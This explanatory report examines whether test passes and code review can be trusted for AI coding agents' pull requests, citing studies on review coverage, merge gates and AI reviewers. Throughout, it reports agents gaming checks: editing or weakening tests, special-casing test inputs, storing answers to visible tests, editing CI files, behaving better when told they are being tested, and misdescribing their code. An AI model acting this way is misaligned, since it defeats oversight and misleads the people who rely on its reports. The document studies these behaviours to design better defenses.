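Of GenProg's 110 passing patches, 104 had the same effect as a single deletion. Removing a feature is an easy way to stop it from failing. If the web shop crashed on orders with a gift message, a patch that dropped gift messages would end the crashes, and the tests would pass as long as none of them checked for the message. Some of the real patches removed safety checks and opened security holes. Qi and colleagues then built a tool, Kali, that could only remove functionality. It did at least as well as the other tools, finding passing patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three.

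*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured the problem with held-out tests, which a patch's author can't see. The researchers collected 998 buggy versions of six small C programs from students in an introductory course. Each program had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment, and a tool generated most of the other to cover every branch of a correct solution. The repair tools worked with one suite, and the researchers scored their patches on the other.

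In the main experiment, GenProg tried to repair 778 of the programs, making 20 attempts on each program with each of four sizes of test suite. About 26% of the 62,240 attempts produced a patch that passed every test GenProg was given, but the median patch passed only 75% of the held-out tests. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were about as likely to break something as to fix something. The students' own fixes also did better on the instructor's tests than on the held-out ones, and the tools did no worse than the students.

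Better tests helped these tools only in some cases. Patches for the student programs passed more of the held-out tests when the tools had more of the instructor's tests to work with. But GenProg found no patches when Qi and colleagues added tests that exposed its wrong patches and ran it again. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) describes a similar attempt on 224 bugs, in which extra generated tests often led to different patches but rarely to correct ones. For a merge gate, finding no patch is still better than accepting a wrong one. The tools' main limitation on larger programs was that they could hardly ever write a correct fix. Current agents have this limitation to a much lesser degree.

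### Retrying until the tests pass

Retrying can make a pass less trustworthy, even with a capable agent. Suppose a team gives an agent 1,000 tasks, half easy and half hard. On an easy task, each attempt is right 90% of the time, passes the tests despite being wrong 2% of the time, and otherwise fails them. On a hard task, each attempt is right 5% of the time, passes despite being wrong 5% of the time, and otherwise fails.

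If the agent gets one attempt per task, 510 changes pass. On the easy tasks, 450 are right and 10 are wrong. On the hard tasks, 25 are right and 25 are wrong. So 35 of the 510 accepted changes, or about 7%, are wrong. The table shows what happens if the agent can try again after a failure.

| Attempts allowed per task | Changes accepted | Wrong changes accepted | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 510 | 35 | 6.9% |
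| 3 | 635 | 79 | 12.4% |
| 10 | 826 | 174 | 21.0% |
| No limit | 1,000 | 261 | 26.1% |

Retrying changes the mix of accepted changes without making any single attempt less reliable. With one attempt, the tests filter out most of the hard tasks, so 90% of the accepted changes are for easy ones. With unlimited attempts, every hard task eventually gets a change that passes, and half of those changes are wrong.

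Retrying adds 264 correct changes and 226 wrong ones. Changes that pass on the first attempt are wrong 7% of the time, compared with 46% for those that need more attempts, but the merge gate treats both the same way. If the agent ran its earlier attempts on its own machine before opening the pull request, GitHub's check records won't include them. A team could have the agent's software log the number of attempts, then have a person review changes that needed several.

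The example assumes that the agent learns nothing from a failure. A real agent reads the error message, which may help it find the right solution or may only help it pass the test.

### Tasks that no correct solution can pass

When code passes its tests, it is usually hard to tell whether the agent did the task honestly or gamed the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tests that contradict the written task. For example, if the web shop offers free shipping on orders of $50 or more, an impossible test would expect a $5 shipping charge on an $80 order. An agent that applies the offer correctly fails this test, so any agent that passes has ignored its instructions.

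They altered the tests for 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard programming puzzles from the LiveCodeBench benchmark to make two impossible versions of each task. The "one-off" version changed a single expected result, and the "conflicting" version required two incompatible results. For the SWE-bench tasks, they discarded any altered test that the official fix could still pass. They instructed agents to prioritize the written task over the tests, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

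Many agents passed anyway. GPT-5 did so on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. The Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, including code that treated the test's input differently from any other input, which a rule against editing tests wouldn't stop.

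These figures show what the 2025 models often did when they couldn't pass the tests honestly. Most tests in real projects are right and an agent can pass them honestly, so the figures don't mean that half of the agents' ordinary passing changes were gamed. Intent is also hard to judge. In one case, Opus 4.1 kept behavior that it was supposed to change, and gave "backward compatibility" as the reason. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether that was an excuse or a misunderstanding. The code is wrong either way, so the difference doesn't matter for a merge gate.

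Across all the models in the experiments, letting an agent resubmit after a failure raised the pass rate on the ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting puzzles under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest. On the more realistic SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording only lowered its rate from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent flag a task for a person and stop worked better there. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's fell much less. The option slightly reduced performance on ordinary tasks, but it seems well worth having in a pipeline that would otherwise keep sending a failed check back to the agent.

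### Rates in 2026

Anthropic has since tested newer models on similar tasks, using coding problems that are impossible to solve. It measured how often the models engaged in "reward hacking", which means getting a good score in a way the task's designers didn't intend. Claude Mythos Preview did this on 37.5% of the problems, or 20.0% when the prompt warned against it, compared with 45.0% and 37.5% for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. These figures come from *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card (the document that reports a model's test results) for Mythos Preview.

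Another way to measure gaming is to plant a shortcut in the task and record which solutions use it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does this for 89 coding tasks. Because the designers know where the shortcut is, software can detect its use without anyone having to judge each solution.

The latest figures come from HoneyBench, a similar benchmark that was still in development in November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, with almost all of the cheating in two environments. The next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30% of runs. In one environment with a planted shortcut, peralice also added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

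| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's impossible coding problems | Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| Same problems, with a warning against hacking | Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Mythos Preview: 20.0% |
| HoneyBench average | Opus 5.5: about 30% | Fable 5.2: about 10% |
| One planted shortcut | Fable 5.1: 57% | Fable 5.2: 34% |
| Same shortcut, with the benchmark line | Fable 5.1: 53% | Fable 5.2: 7% |

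The rates fell on each of these tests, by between about a sixth and more than four-fifths. The tests differ too much to combine into one trend, so Opus 4.1's 50% on ImpossibleBench and Fable 5.2's 10% on HoneyBench do not show a fivefold improvement.

The last two rows are a reason to doubt the low figures. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut far less often when the prompt said it was being tested, and a model may also infer this without being told. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a related result from Anthropic's behavioral audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, evidence from inside the model suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. A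 team's own CI jobs aren't labeled as a benchmark, so models may take the shortcut more often there than in laboratory tests.

peralice also gave Fable 5.2 a benchmark task whose scoring had real, unplanned flaws, and the model exploited them. The tentative conclusion was that Fable 5.2 takes advantage of weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and has mainly improved at avoiding recognizable traps. Ordinary test suites are much more like weak scoring than like planted traps. In some of the HoneyBench runs, the model's description of its solution also gave different numbers from the ones in its code, which hid a real difference in what the code did. A reviewer who read only the description of such a pull request would be misled.

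Cursor, which makes a coding tool, compared benchmark scores under the usual setup, where agents could sometimes get at the known fixes, with scores under a stricter one. Opus 4.8's pass rate dropped from 91.2% to 82.0% under the stricter setup. In contrast to the trend above, Cursor found this kind of gaming far more common in newer models than in older ones, though less so in the GPT models. It reported that its own model had the largest gap between setups on one of the benchmarks. Such gaming matters a lot for comparing models but less for a merge gate, because a new feature rarely has a published solution to copy, and a correct fix is still correct if the agent copied it.

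### Visible tests passed, hidden tests failed

Impossible tasks and planted shortcuts measure how often agents game tests, but a team also needs to know how much a pass overstates the quality of the code. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 30 large programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Agents got a written specification and a visible test suite that checked one feature at a time. Held-out tests combined the same features, as the specification required. In the web shop, the visible tests might check discount codes and shipping charges separately, and a held-out test would place a discounted order and check the total.

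The agents included Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and a third tool with several other models. Nearly all scored close to the maximum on the visible tests but much lower on the held-out tests. In one comparison, Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps, and larger programs tended to have bigger ones. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

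In the most extreme case, Codex was asked to write a C compiler, which translates programs into a form the computer can run. It produced a "compiler" that only stored the answers for the visible test programs. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The surrounding search procedure kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler. This is the same selection effect as in the retry example, but with a much worse result.

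Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, the agent had built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping results couldn't handle columns that came from joining two tables. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", but that term is too broad because it also covers honest attempts that fell short. Still, a team that merges any code that passes its tests would have accepted both the fake compiler and the faulty database.

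Giving the agents more time to search didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse. When the visible tests included combinations of features, the database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the compiler's grew by 25. The extra tests seem to have helped when the agent was able to write the right code but previously had no reason to.

### Changes that edit their own checks

An agent can also affect its result by changing the files that define the CI jobs, and there are often good reasons to do so. Suppose an agent adds PDF invoices to the web shop, and the build fails because the CI machine lacks the library that makes PDFs. The agent has to edit the CI file to install it. If the agent also removes a slow group of tests from that file because they kept timing out, the check still appears on the pull request as "tests" with the conclusion "success", but it no longer runs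 those tests.

A check provides independent evidence about a change only if the change can't alter the check. In this example, the pull request passed checks that it had changed. The invoice code may be fine, and the removed tests might have passed, but the result can't show either, because the same "success" would have appeared if those tests had failed.

Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, looked at how often people inspect changes like this. They studied merged pull requests from June and July 2025 in two datasets of popular GitHub projects. About 4.5% of the agents' pull requests changed both application code and deployment files, which included CI files, server settings and some scripts. Between 72% and 77% of those touched CI files. Where possible, they paired each pull request that changed both with a similar one that changed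 only application code, then counted how many in each group had merged with no comment or review from anyone but the author.

| Author and dataset | Pairs | Code only, no outside review or comment | Code and deployment files, no outside review or comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev | 687 | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M | 80 | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| People, MOSAIC-3M | 79 | 21.5% | 19.0% |

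Roughly half of the agents' changes to deployment files merged without any visible inspection by an outside person, compared with about a fifth of the human ones. Those agent changes merged in a median of about half an hour. Changes that touched deployment files got slightly more review than other changes in one dataset and less in the other, though the second result rests on only 80 pairs and could be chance.

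Some of the difference could come from maintainers who run agents on their own projects and merge the results. To check this, Soualhi and Suleiman looked separately at contributors who had no formal role in the project. In that group, 82.7% of people's pull requests got an outside review, compared with 63.6% of agents' pull requests. These percentages cover all kinds of changes, not only those to deployment files.

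Here too, a maintainer could have read the code without leaving a comment, so "no outside review" doesn't mean that nobody read it. The data also predate most current models and the wider use of automatic merging, so the share could now be higher or lower.

A team can get independent evidence by running the main branch's version of the CI file on the new code. That won't work for the PDF invoices, because the old file doesn't install the library. In that case, the team can put the CI edit in its own pull request, have a person approve it, and then use the approved version to test the invoice code.

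### How well the defenses work

Held-out tests have the strongest direct evidence. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, the pass rate on impossible tasks fell to nearly zero. Performance on ordinary tasks also fell, because the agents lost useful feedback. A team can avoid much of that loss by showing the agent one set of tests and keeping a second set for the merge gate, as in SpecBench.

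Suppose the team with the 1,000 tasks adds held-out tests that catch 80% of the wrong changes that pass the visible ones, and never reject a correct change. If the agent can retry without limit on the visible tests but gets only one submission to the held-out ones, the share of wrong changes falls from 26% to about 6.6%. If the agent can instead keep trying until both sets pass, the share falls to about 8.6%. The held-out tests are still very useful in that case, as long as the agent learns only that a rejected change failed.

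An agent that sees which held-out test failed, and why, can start fitting its code to that test too. It may learn something even from a score. The students in Smith and colleagues' course saw only how many of the instructor's tests they had passed, but their programs still fitted those tests better than the independent tests. So a team should limit how often an agent can submit to the held-out tests and how much it learns from them, and replace any tests it has seen.

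StrongDM, a company that makes access-control software, built its 2026 "software factory" around held-out tests. Agents write the code, people don't review it, and StrongDM keeps the test scenarios outside the code that the agents work on. The design is sensible given these experiments. But to show how well it works, StrongDM would need to count the defects that got past the scenarios, since held-out tests miss defects too. Zhao and colleagues also cite a benchmark, EvilGenie, on which AI judges were better than held-out tests at detecting gamed solutions.

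The evidence for having a separate party write the tests is more indirect. In Smith and colleagues' experiments, patches built with the instructor's tests did much better on held-out tests than patches built with tool-generated tests. The instructor worked from the assignment and the tool from a correct solution, so the result supports basing tests on the requirements. But one suite was also written by a person and the other by a tool, and the experiments don't show which difference caused the result. A second agent is only partly a separate party, because if it is a copy of the first, it could easily misread the same requirement.

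In ImpossibleBench, making the test files read-only stopped agents from editing the tests, but not from writing code that treats the test inputs as special cases. It reduced cheating most for models like Opus 4.1 that mainly edited tests, and it didn't lower the agents' performance on ordinary tasks. Zhong and colleagues recommend read-only tests where hiding them isn't practical.

A total ban on editing tests would also block legitimate work. The original fix to the invoice dates had to change any old test that expected the month first. One workable rule would let agents add tests freely but require a person's approval for any change that edits or deletes an existing test. For deployment files, Soualhi and Suleiman similarly recommend requiring a person's approval through GitHub's code-owner settings and turning off auto-merge for any pull request that touches those files. They didn't test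 how well this works. It would have stopped the unreviewed merges they counted, but a hurried reviewer could still approve the same changes.

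## What human review added to a passing check

A team that merges code automatically when checks pass loses whatever its reviewers contributed. Reviewers caught bugs, though probably fewer than their teams expected. They also did work that kept the checks useful, which a team can lose without noticing.

### What reviewers expect to find and what they find

Formal code review dates from 1976, when Fagan described inspections in which a group met to go through code line by line. Most teams have since moved to a lighter process in which one or two colleagues read the diff in a tool when they have time. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, studied this lighter process at Microsoft. They watched 17 people review code and interviewed them, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by topic.

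Finding defects was the top reason people gave for reviewing code. One senior tester said that reviews were sometimes "a cheaper form of bug finding than testing". But only a small share of review comments concerned defects, and most of those were about minor logic errors. Reviews helped more than people expected with spreading knowledge, keeping colleagues aware of one another's work and producing better solutions.

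The sample includes only comments from discussions with at least two comments, so it leaves out silent approvals. Counting comments also gives a remark about a variable's name the same weight as one about customers paying the wrong price. The result describes what reviewers wrote about, which is only loosely related to how many serious defects they stopped.

Bacchelli and Bird also found that reviewing depends mainly on understanding the change and its context. In the web shop's shipping function, `total > 50` looks sensible in the diff. A reviewer would spot the mistake only if they knew that the offer covers orders of exactly $50.

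*Code Smells Detection via Modern Code Review* (2022) cites a finding that after projects adopted CI, the number of comments per review fell while the number of changes made during review stayed the same. One plausible explanation is that code authors were now fixing problems reported by failed checks, which reviewers previously had to point out.

### Whether more review means fewer defects

In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) looked for a link between review and later defects in three open-source projects: Qt, a framework for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images and graphics. Coverage meant the share of changes that were reviewed, and participation meant how involved the reviewers were, for example whether they discussed a change or just approved it. For each part of the code, the researchers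 counted the defects fixed in the six months after a release. In their statistical models, they adjusted for other things that predict defects, such as the code's size, its earlier defects and how much of it had changed.

Parts of the code with low review coverage had up to two more defects than the models otherwise predicted, and parts with low review participation had up to five more. Coverage added significant explanatory power in only two of the four releases. In Qt and ITK, reviews covered at least 95% of all changes, which may have left too little variation to detect an effect. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2015), in *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices*, extended the work to reviewers' expertise and found that it was also linked to defects.

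These are correlations, and they could mislead. A neglected part of the web shop might get little review and also have few tests, and the missing tests could be what lets the defects through. The correlations could also make review look harmful. If the team discusses every payment change at length because payments are hard to get right, the payment code could have both the most review and the most defects.

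*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) repeated the analysis on the original Qt data and then on Google's Chrome browser. The researchers couldn't confirm that the review measures predicted defects. The apparent effect of review changed from one release to the next and depended heavily on which other variables they included in the model. For Qt 5.0, removing all the review measures only lowered the share of variation the model explained from 62% to 61%. Earlier defects and the amount of changed code were much more reliable predictors.

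They then used Bayesian networks, which map how variables depend on one another, and found no direct link between the review measures and later defects. Changes that nobody discussed tended to be in files that already had many defects, and those files went on to have more. When they discussed this with McIntosh, he agreed that review measures were unlikely to explain more than the traditional ones.

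This doesn't show that review is useless, because nearly everything in these projects was reviewed. The data compare more review with less and provide little evidence about having none. If attentive reviewers concentrate on risky code, that could also hide their effect, as in the payments example. The best evidence that reading catches faults that tests miss still comes from experiments, such as the railway signaling experiment that Littlewood and colleagues used. But the readers in that experiment were looking for planted faults, and a colleague with ten pull requests waiting may read far less carefully.

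### Jobs that a test can't do

Somebody also has to decide whether a change should be made. Suppose an agent adds a loyalty discount to the web shop a month after the owners decided to stop offering discounts. The code could be correct and pass every test, but the owners still wouldn't want it.

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 agent pull requests that popular open-source projects had rejected. Only 36% showed a clear technical failure, such as a failing test. Another 31% had been closed for reasons such as duplication, inactivity or being overtaken by another change, and the rest showed no reason. Tests alone would stop many of the technical failures but would let a working duplicate through.

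*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code in early 2025. Projects accepted 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of the same developers' other pull requests. Most rejections were due to the project's circumstances, such as a preference for another solution, rather than faults in the code.

Reviewers also notice when tests are missing or weak. Peralta and colleagues also examined 364 merged agent pull requests and found that reviewers who stepped in often did so over missing tests, CI settings or the project's conventions, and less often over the main function of the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a finding that projects rejected AI-generated pull requests more often than human ones for inadequate testing and incomplete work.

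Agents can do some of this work themselves. In a sample that Watanabe and colleagues classified by hand, 18.8% of the merged agent pull requests added or changed tests, compared with 4.5% of the human ones. One agent pull request raised a project's test coverage from 70% to 94%. That is useful, but as with the shipping tests, high coverage doesn't establish that the expected results are right.

A reviewer may also notice that a change edits its own checks, for instance by removing a slow group of tests from the CI file. Every careful review leaves a second person who understands the code, which Manji points out that approval counts don't capture. Someone who knows what the shipping code is for can also recognize a test that expects the wrong charge.

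### How a check decays when nobody reads its changes

Suppose an agent reorganizes the shop's shipping code, and the test that expects a $0 charge on an $80 order stops working. The agent replaces it with a test that only checks that the function returns some number. All the tests pass and the change merges. Two months later, another change accidentally charges everyone $5 for shipping, and the tests still pass.

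Nobody read the earlier diff, the only one that showed the test getting weaker. A reviewer who reads the later change is unlikely to notice the weak test, because it isn't in that diff.

A check can also become weaker without anyone editing it. If the shop adds gift cards and a second currency but hardly any tests for them, the "tests" job covers a smaller share of what the shop does, but its result is still "success".

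In the running example, the checks catch 60% of defective changes. If they lose 2% of that ability every month, they catch only about 47% after a year, and the share of passing changes that are defective rises from 9.5% to 12.2%. The share of all changes that pass also rises, from 84% to nearly 87%, so a manager who sees only the pass rate could easily conclude that the code is improving.

Some evidence suggests people are least likely to read the changes where this can happen. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, looked at projects that merge some pull requests without human review. In those projects, 69% of agents' test changes merged without human review, compared with 41% of their refactorings (changes to code structure that should preserve behavior) and 25% of their bug fixes. For human authors, the figures ranged from 8% to 14% across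 all types of change. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects choose what to review by how risky it seems. A test change affects how much every later pass proves, even though it seems safe because it can't overcharge a customer by itself.

Agents' changes to the files that control CI often get no visible outside inspection either, as Soualhi and Suleiman found.

A team that stops reading changes therefore needs another way to notice when its checks get weaker. Every month, it could put a few fixed bugs back into a copy of the code and see whether the checks still fail. That would catch the weakened shipping test if the shop had once fixed a shipping bug, but it wouldn't help much with new features, which have no past bugs to put back.

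### How often people review agents' changes

Published estimates of the share of agent pull requests that get no review range from about a third to more than four-fifths, mostly because the counts differ in what they include.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) uses AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. Agarwal and colleagues collected the full histories of 2,860 projects up to February 2026. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) covers a much smaller set of 230 merged pull requests from May and June 2026. The table compares the results of these three studies with those of Peralta and colleagues. Agarwal and colleagues' figures for review by someone other than the author are sums of the categories they report.

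| Source and sample | What counts as review | Agent pull requests without it | Human pull requests without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues, all 33,596 agent pull requests | Any recorded review, by a person or an AI | 61.4% | – |
| Same sample | Any recorded review by a person | 84% | – |
| Duma and colleagues, projects with both kinds of author | Any recorded review by a person | 69.9% | 69.2% |
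| Agarwal and colleagues, merged, averaged by project | Any human review, including by the author | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Same sample | Review by someone other than the author | 74.6% | 52.0% |
| Amplifying, merged | A human reviewer other than the author | 44.3% | – |
| Peralta and colleagues, 364 merged | Feedback that led to a revision, or a reviewer's own edits | 79.1% | – |

The measured review rate depends heavily on the choice of projects. In the full set that Duma and colleagues used, 61.4% of agent pull requests had no recorded review. In projects that also had human pull requests, the figure was 28.9%, and people took part about equally often whether the author was a person or an agent. So the 61.4% probably reflects where agents were working at least as much as how maintainers treated them.

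Duma and colleagues also count a silent approval as no review, because the record doesn't show whether anyone read the code. But they count every human comment as participation, including instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix a style error. These instructions made up about a quarter of the human comments on agent pull requests in those shared projects, and only 1.6% of the comments on human pull requests.

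In Agarwal and colleagues' data, the person who ran the agent was the only human reviewer for 40.1% of agent pull requests. If the agent is considered the author, that person's review is independent, and about 65% of agent pull requests got an independent human review, compared with 48% of human ones. If the agent is considered a tool, the operator was reviewing their own work, and the agents' share drops to about 25%. For a merge gate, how independent the review is depends on what the operator did. Someone who wrote one sentence of instructions and then read the code carefully is fairly independent of it, but could still have asked for the wrong thing.

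The 79.1% from Peralta and colleagues (288 of 364) counts cases where they saw no feedback that led to a revision and no edits by a reviewer. This would include a good change that a maintainer read closely and approved, so the figure doesn't measure how often review was absent. They also describe their sample as limited to pull requests with human comments, but that filter removed only 11% of the original set. Duma and colleagues found that 84% of the same collection had no human review, which is hard to reconcile with so small a reduction. The filter may therefore have kept many pull requests that had no comments at all.

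The results also depend on the mix of agents. OpenAI's Codex accounted for 167 of the 364 merged pull requests, and 165 of those showed no feedback loop. Reviewers gave feedback on or edited 29 of the 49 from GitHub's Copilot. The two definitions can give opposite impressions of the same agent. Peralta and colleagues saw no feedback loop in 30 of 33 merged pull requests from Cursor, while Amplifying found a human reviewer on 87.5% of Cursor's. The studies cover different periods, but both could be right if people usually approved Cursor's changes as they were.

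An average of project rates can also differ greatly from the rate across all pull requests. If one project merges 10% of its 900 pull requests without review and another merges 90% of its 100, the two rates average 50%, but only 18% of all the pull requests went unreviewed. Agarwal and colleagues' 34.5% is an average of project rates over the whole period. They also pooled all the pull requests, and by that measure the share of merged agent work without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the human rate of about 14%.

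This large shift toward review could mean that maintainers became more careful, or that large projects with strict rules began to use agents more and came to dominate the total. Most of the increase came from agent changes getting some human review, often by the operator alone, and less came from other people joining the review.

Agarwal and colleagues also cite an analysis in which maintainers auto-merged agents' pull requests more often than human ones. Projects tended to auto-merge either all of their agents' work or none of it, so an overall rate can be far from the rate in almost any single project. More mature projects mostly auto-merged none. The auto-merged changes were smaller and more focused, and maintainers were more cautious about changes that deleted existing code.

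All these counts come from public repositories. A company's private code could get much more review, or much less.

### The case that silent approvals add little

Many approvals carry no comment and take minutes, so a team might reasonably decide it would lose little by dropping them. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, half of the agent pull requests and 38% of the human ones had no review comments. The web-hosting company Vercel found that over half of its approvals had no comments, and at Bashi AI, agents submitted the only approval for 71 merges. Amplifying reports a median time to merge of 11 minutes for Codex and 17 for Devin.

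The arithmetic supports part of this argument. In the running example, a reviewer who misses 90% of the defects that the tests missed barely lowers the share of defective changes, and one who approves without reading doesn't lower it at all. Approvals given without reading may even do harm if other people assume from them that somebody has checked the code.

But a reviewer may read a change and approve it without comment. Of the 840 changes that pass the checks in the example, 760 are sound. A perfect reviewer would approve all 760, perhaps silently, so about 90% of that reviewer's decisions could look like rubber-stamping. The value of the review would come from catching the other 80. To judge the value of its reviews, a team should look at what reviewers stopped or changed, not at how many approvals have comments.

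Comments may also mean different things on human and agent pull requests. According to *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, each additional reviewer comment raised the odds of merging by 2.7% for human pull requests but lowered them by 2.8% for agent ones. This fits the idea that people mostly comment on an agent's change when something is wrong with it. If so, some agent pull requests get no comments because the code is good.

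Review speed is ambiguous as well. Krutauz and colleagues call a review rushed if it goes faster than 200 lines an hour. At that pace, a 20-line fix takes six minutes, so a quick approval of a small change can be careful. The 1,325-line redesign at Bashi AI would take more than six and a half hours. The time between opening and approval includes waiting, so a short interval can sometimes show that a review was too fast, but a long one doesn't show that anyone read slowly.

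Watanabe and colleagues found that 45.1% of merged Claude Code pull requests needed revision before merging, and that 47.7% of the revised ones got bug fixes. This suggests that roughly one in five merged pull requests had a bug fixed before it went in. Some of those fixes may have followed a failed test or the author's own second look, so they can't all be attributed to reviewers. The figures may also be dated, because agents have improved a great deal since early 2025. Human pull requests needed revision almost as often, at 41.5%.

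### Whether reviewers pay less attention over time

People who work with a reliable automated system may come to trust it too much and stop checking its output, a tendency called automation bias. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 11,429 reviews from AIDev by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. They compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones.

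| Measure | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Between January and June 2025, approval of agents' pull requests rose, while approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% to 29.1%. This suggests that reviewers didn't simply become more lenient in general. The agents' pull requests didn't get smaller over the period, so easier reading probably doesn't explain the rise either.

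Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because a reviewer who finds fewer problems will approve more and comment less, even while reading just as closely. Agents did improve during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the data don't measure the quality of the approved code. The median time to a review also rose, from 3.9 hours in people's earlier reviews to 13.5 in their later ones, but this includes time in the queue and may only mean that reviewers were busier.

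Agarwal and colleagues found that people were reviewing more of the agents' work. Their finding and these results can both be true, because theirs is about how many changes get a review and these are about what happens in each review. If maintainers spread the same number of hours over more pull requests, more changes get a review but each review is less thorough.

There are signs that AI-generated code puts more pressure on reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence linking AI contributions to this pressure and to defensive practices in open-source projects.

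Agarwal and colleagues used AI models to help classify 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review. Developers commonly complained that an engineer facing hundreds of agent pull requests starts "skimming, not reading", and that agents' code looks so polished that reviewers check it less carefully. Others said they had become more suspicious and now read every line. These are opinions, many from early adopters and companies with products to sell, so they help identify what might be happening but don't show how often it happens.

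None of these studies planted known defects in agents' pull requests and counted how many the reviewers caught. A team could do this to estimate its reviewers' miss rate, which it can't estimate from approval rates or comment counts. It would need the reviewers' consent and a way to stop the planted defects from merging.

Until then, the evidence supports reviewing fewer changes carefully more than it supports keeping every approval or dropping them all. Suppose a team has time to read only a fifth of its 840 passing changes carefully, and careful reading catches half of the defects. Picking changes at random would catch about 8 of the 80 defective ones. Picking a fifth that contains half of the defects would catch 20 for the same effort. That fifth should also include changes to the tests and CI files, even though they rarely look dangerous, because a mistake there makes the checks less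 reliable for the changes nobody reads.

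## AI reviewers as the second check

If a team can't read every change carefully, it can have an AI model read all of them. As with a human reviewer, the model's approval adds evidence only if the model can catch defects that the tests miss. An AI reviewer may also share blind spots with the coding agent that wrote the change, especially if both run on the same model.

### How an AI review works

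An AI review usually starts when someone opens a pull request. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the company's review product runs several agents that look for bugs in parallel. The agents then check each suspected bug to remove false alarms and rank the rest by severity. The author gets one summary comment and notes on particular lines. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and generally costs $15 to $25.

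The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare built its own system, which Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes in detail. A change goes through these steps:

1. Software removes clutter, such as most generated files, from the diff and sorts the change by size and risk. A change of ten lines or fewer usually gets one general reviewer. A change of more than 100 lines, or one that touches security code, gets all the specialists.
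2. Up to seven specialists each examine one subject, such as security, performance or code quality. Their instructions also list what to ignore.
3. Each specialist labels its findings as critical problems, warnings or suggestions.
4. A coordinator, which runs on a stronger model for larger changes, merges duplicate findings and drops the doubtful ones. If it isn't sure about a finding, it reads the source code.
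5. The coordinator approves the change, withdraws an earlier approval or blocks the merge.

The seven specialists look for different kinds of problems. The security specialist doesn't check for wrong shipping charges, for example, so if the code-quality specialist misses the web shop's $50 boundary error, the others probably will too. The coordinator can also discard a report of a real defect along with the false alarms.

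### What the companies' figures measure

After Anthropic introduced its AI review system, the share of its pull requests that got substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The system flagged issues in 84% of pull requests with over 1,000 changed lines and in 31% of those with under 50. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The system also caught a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken the login for a service, and the engineer said they wouldn't have caught it.

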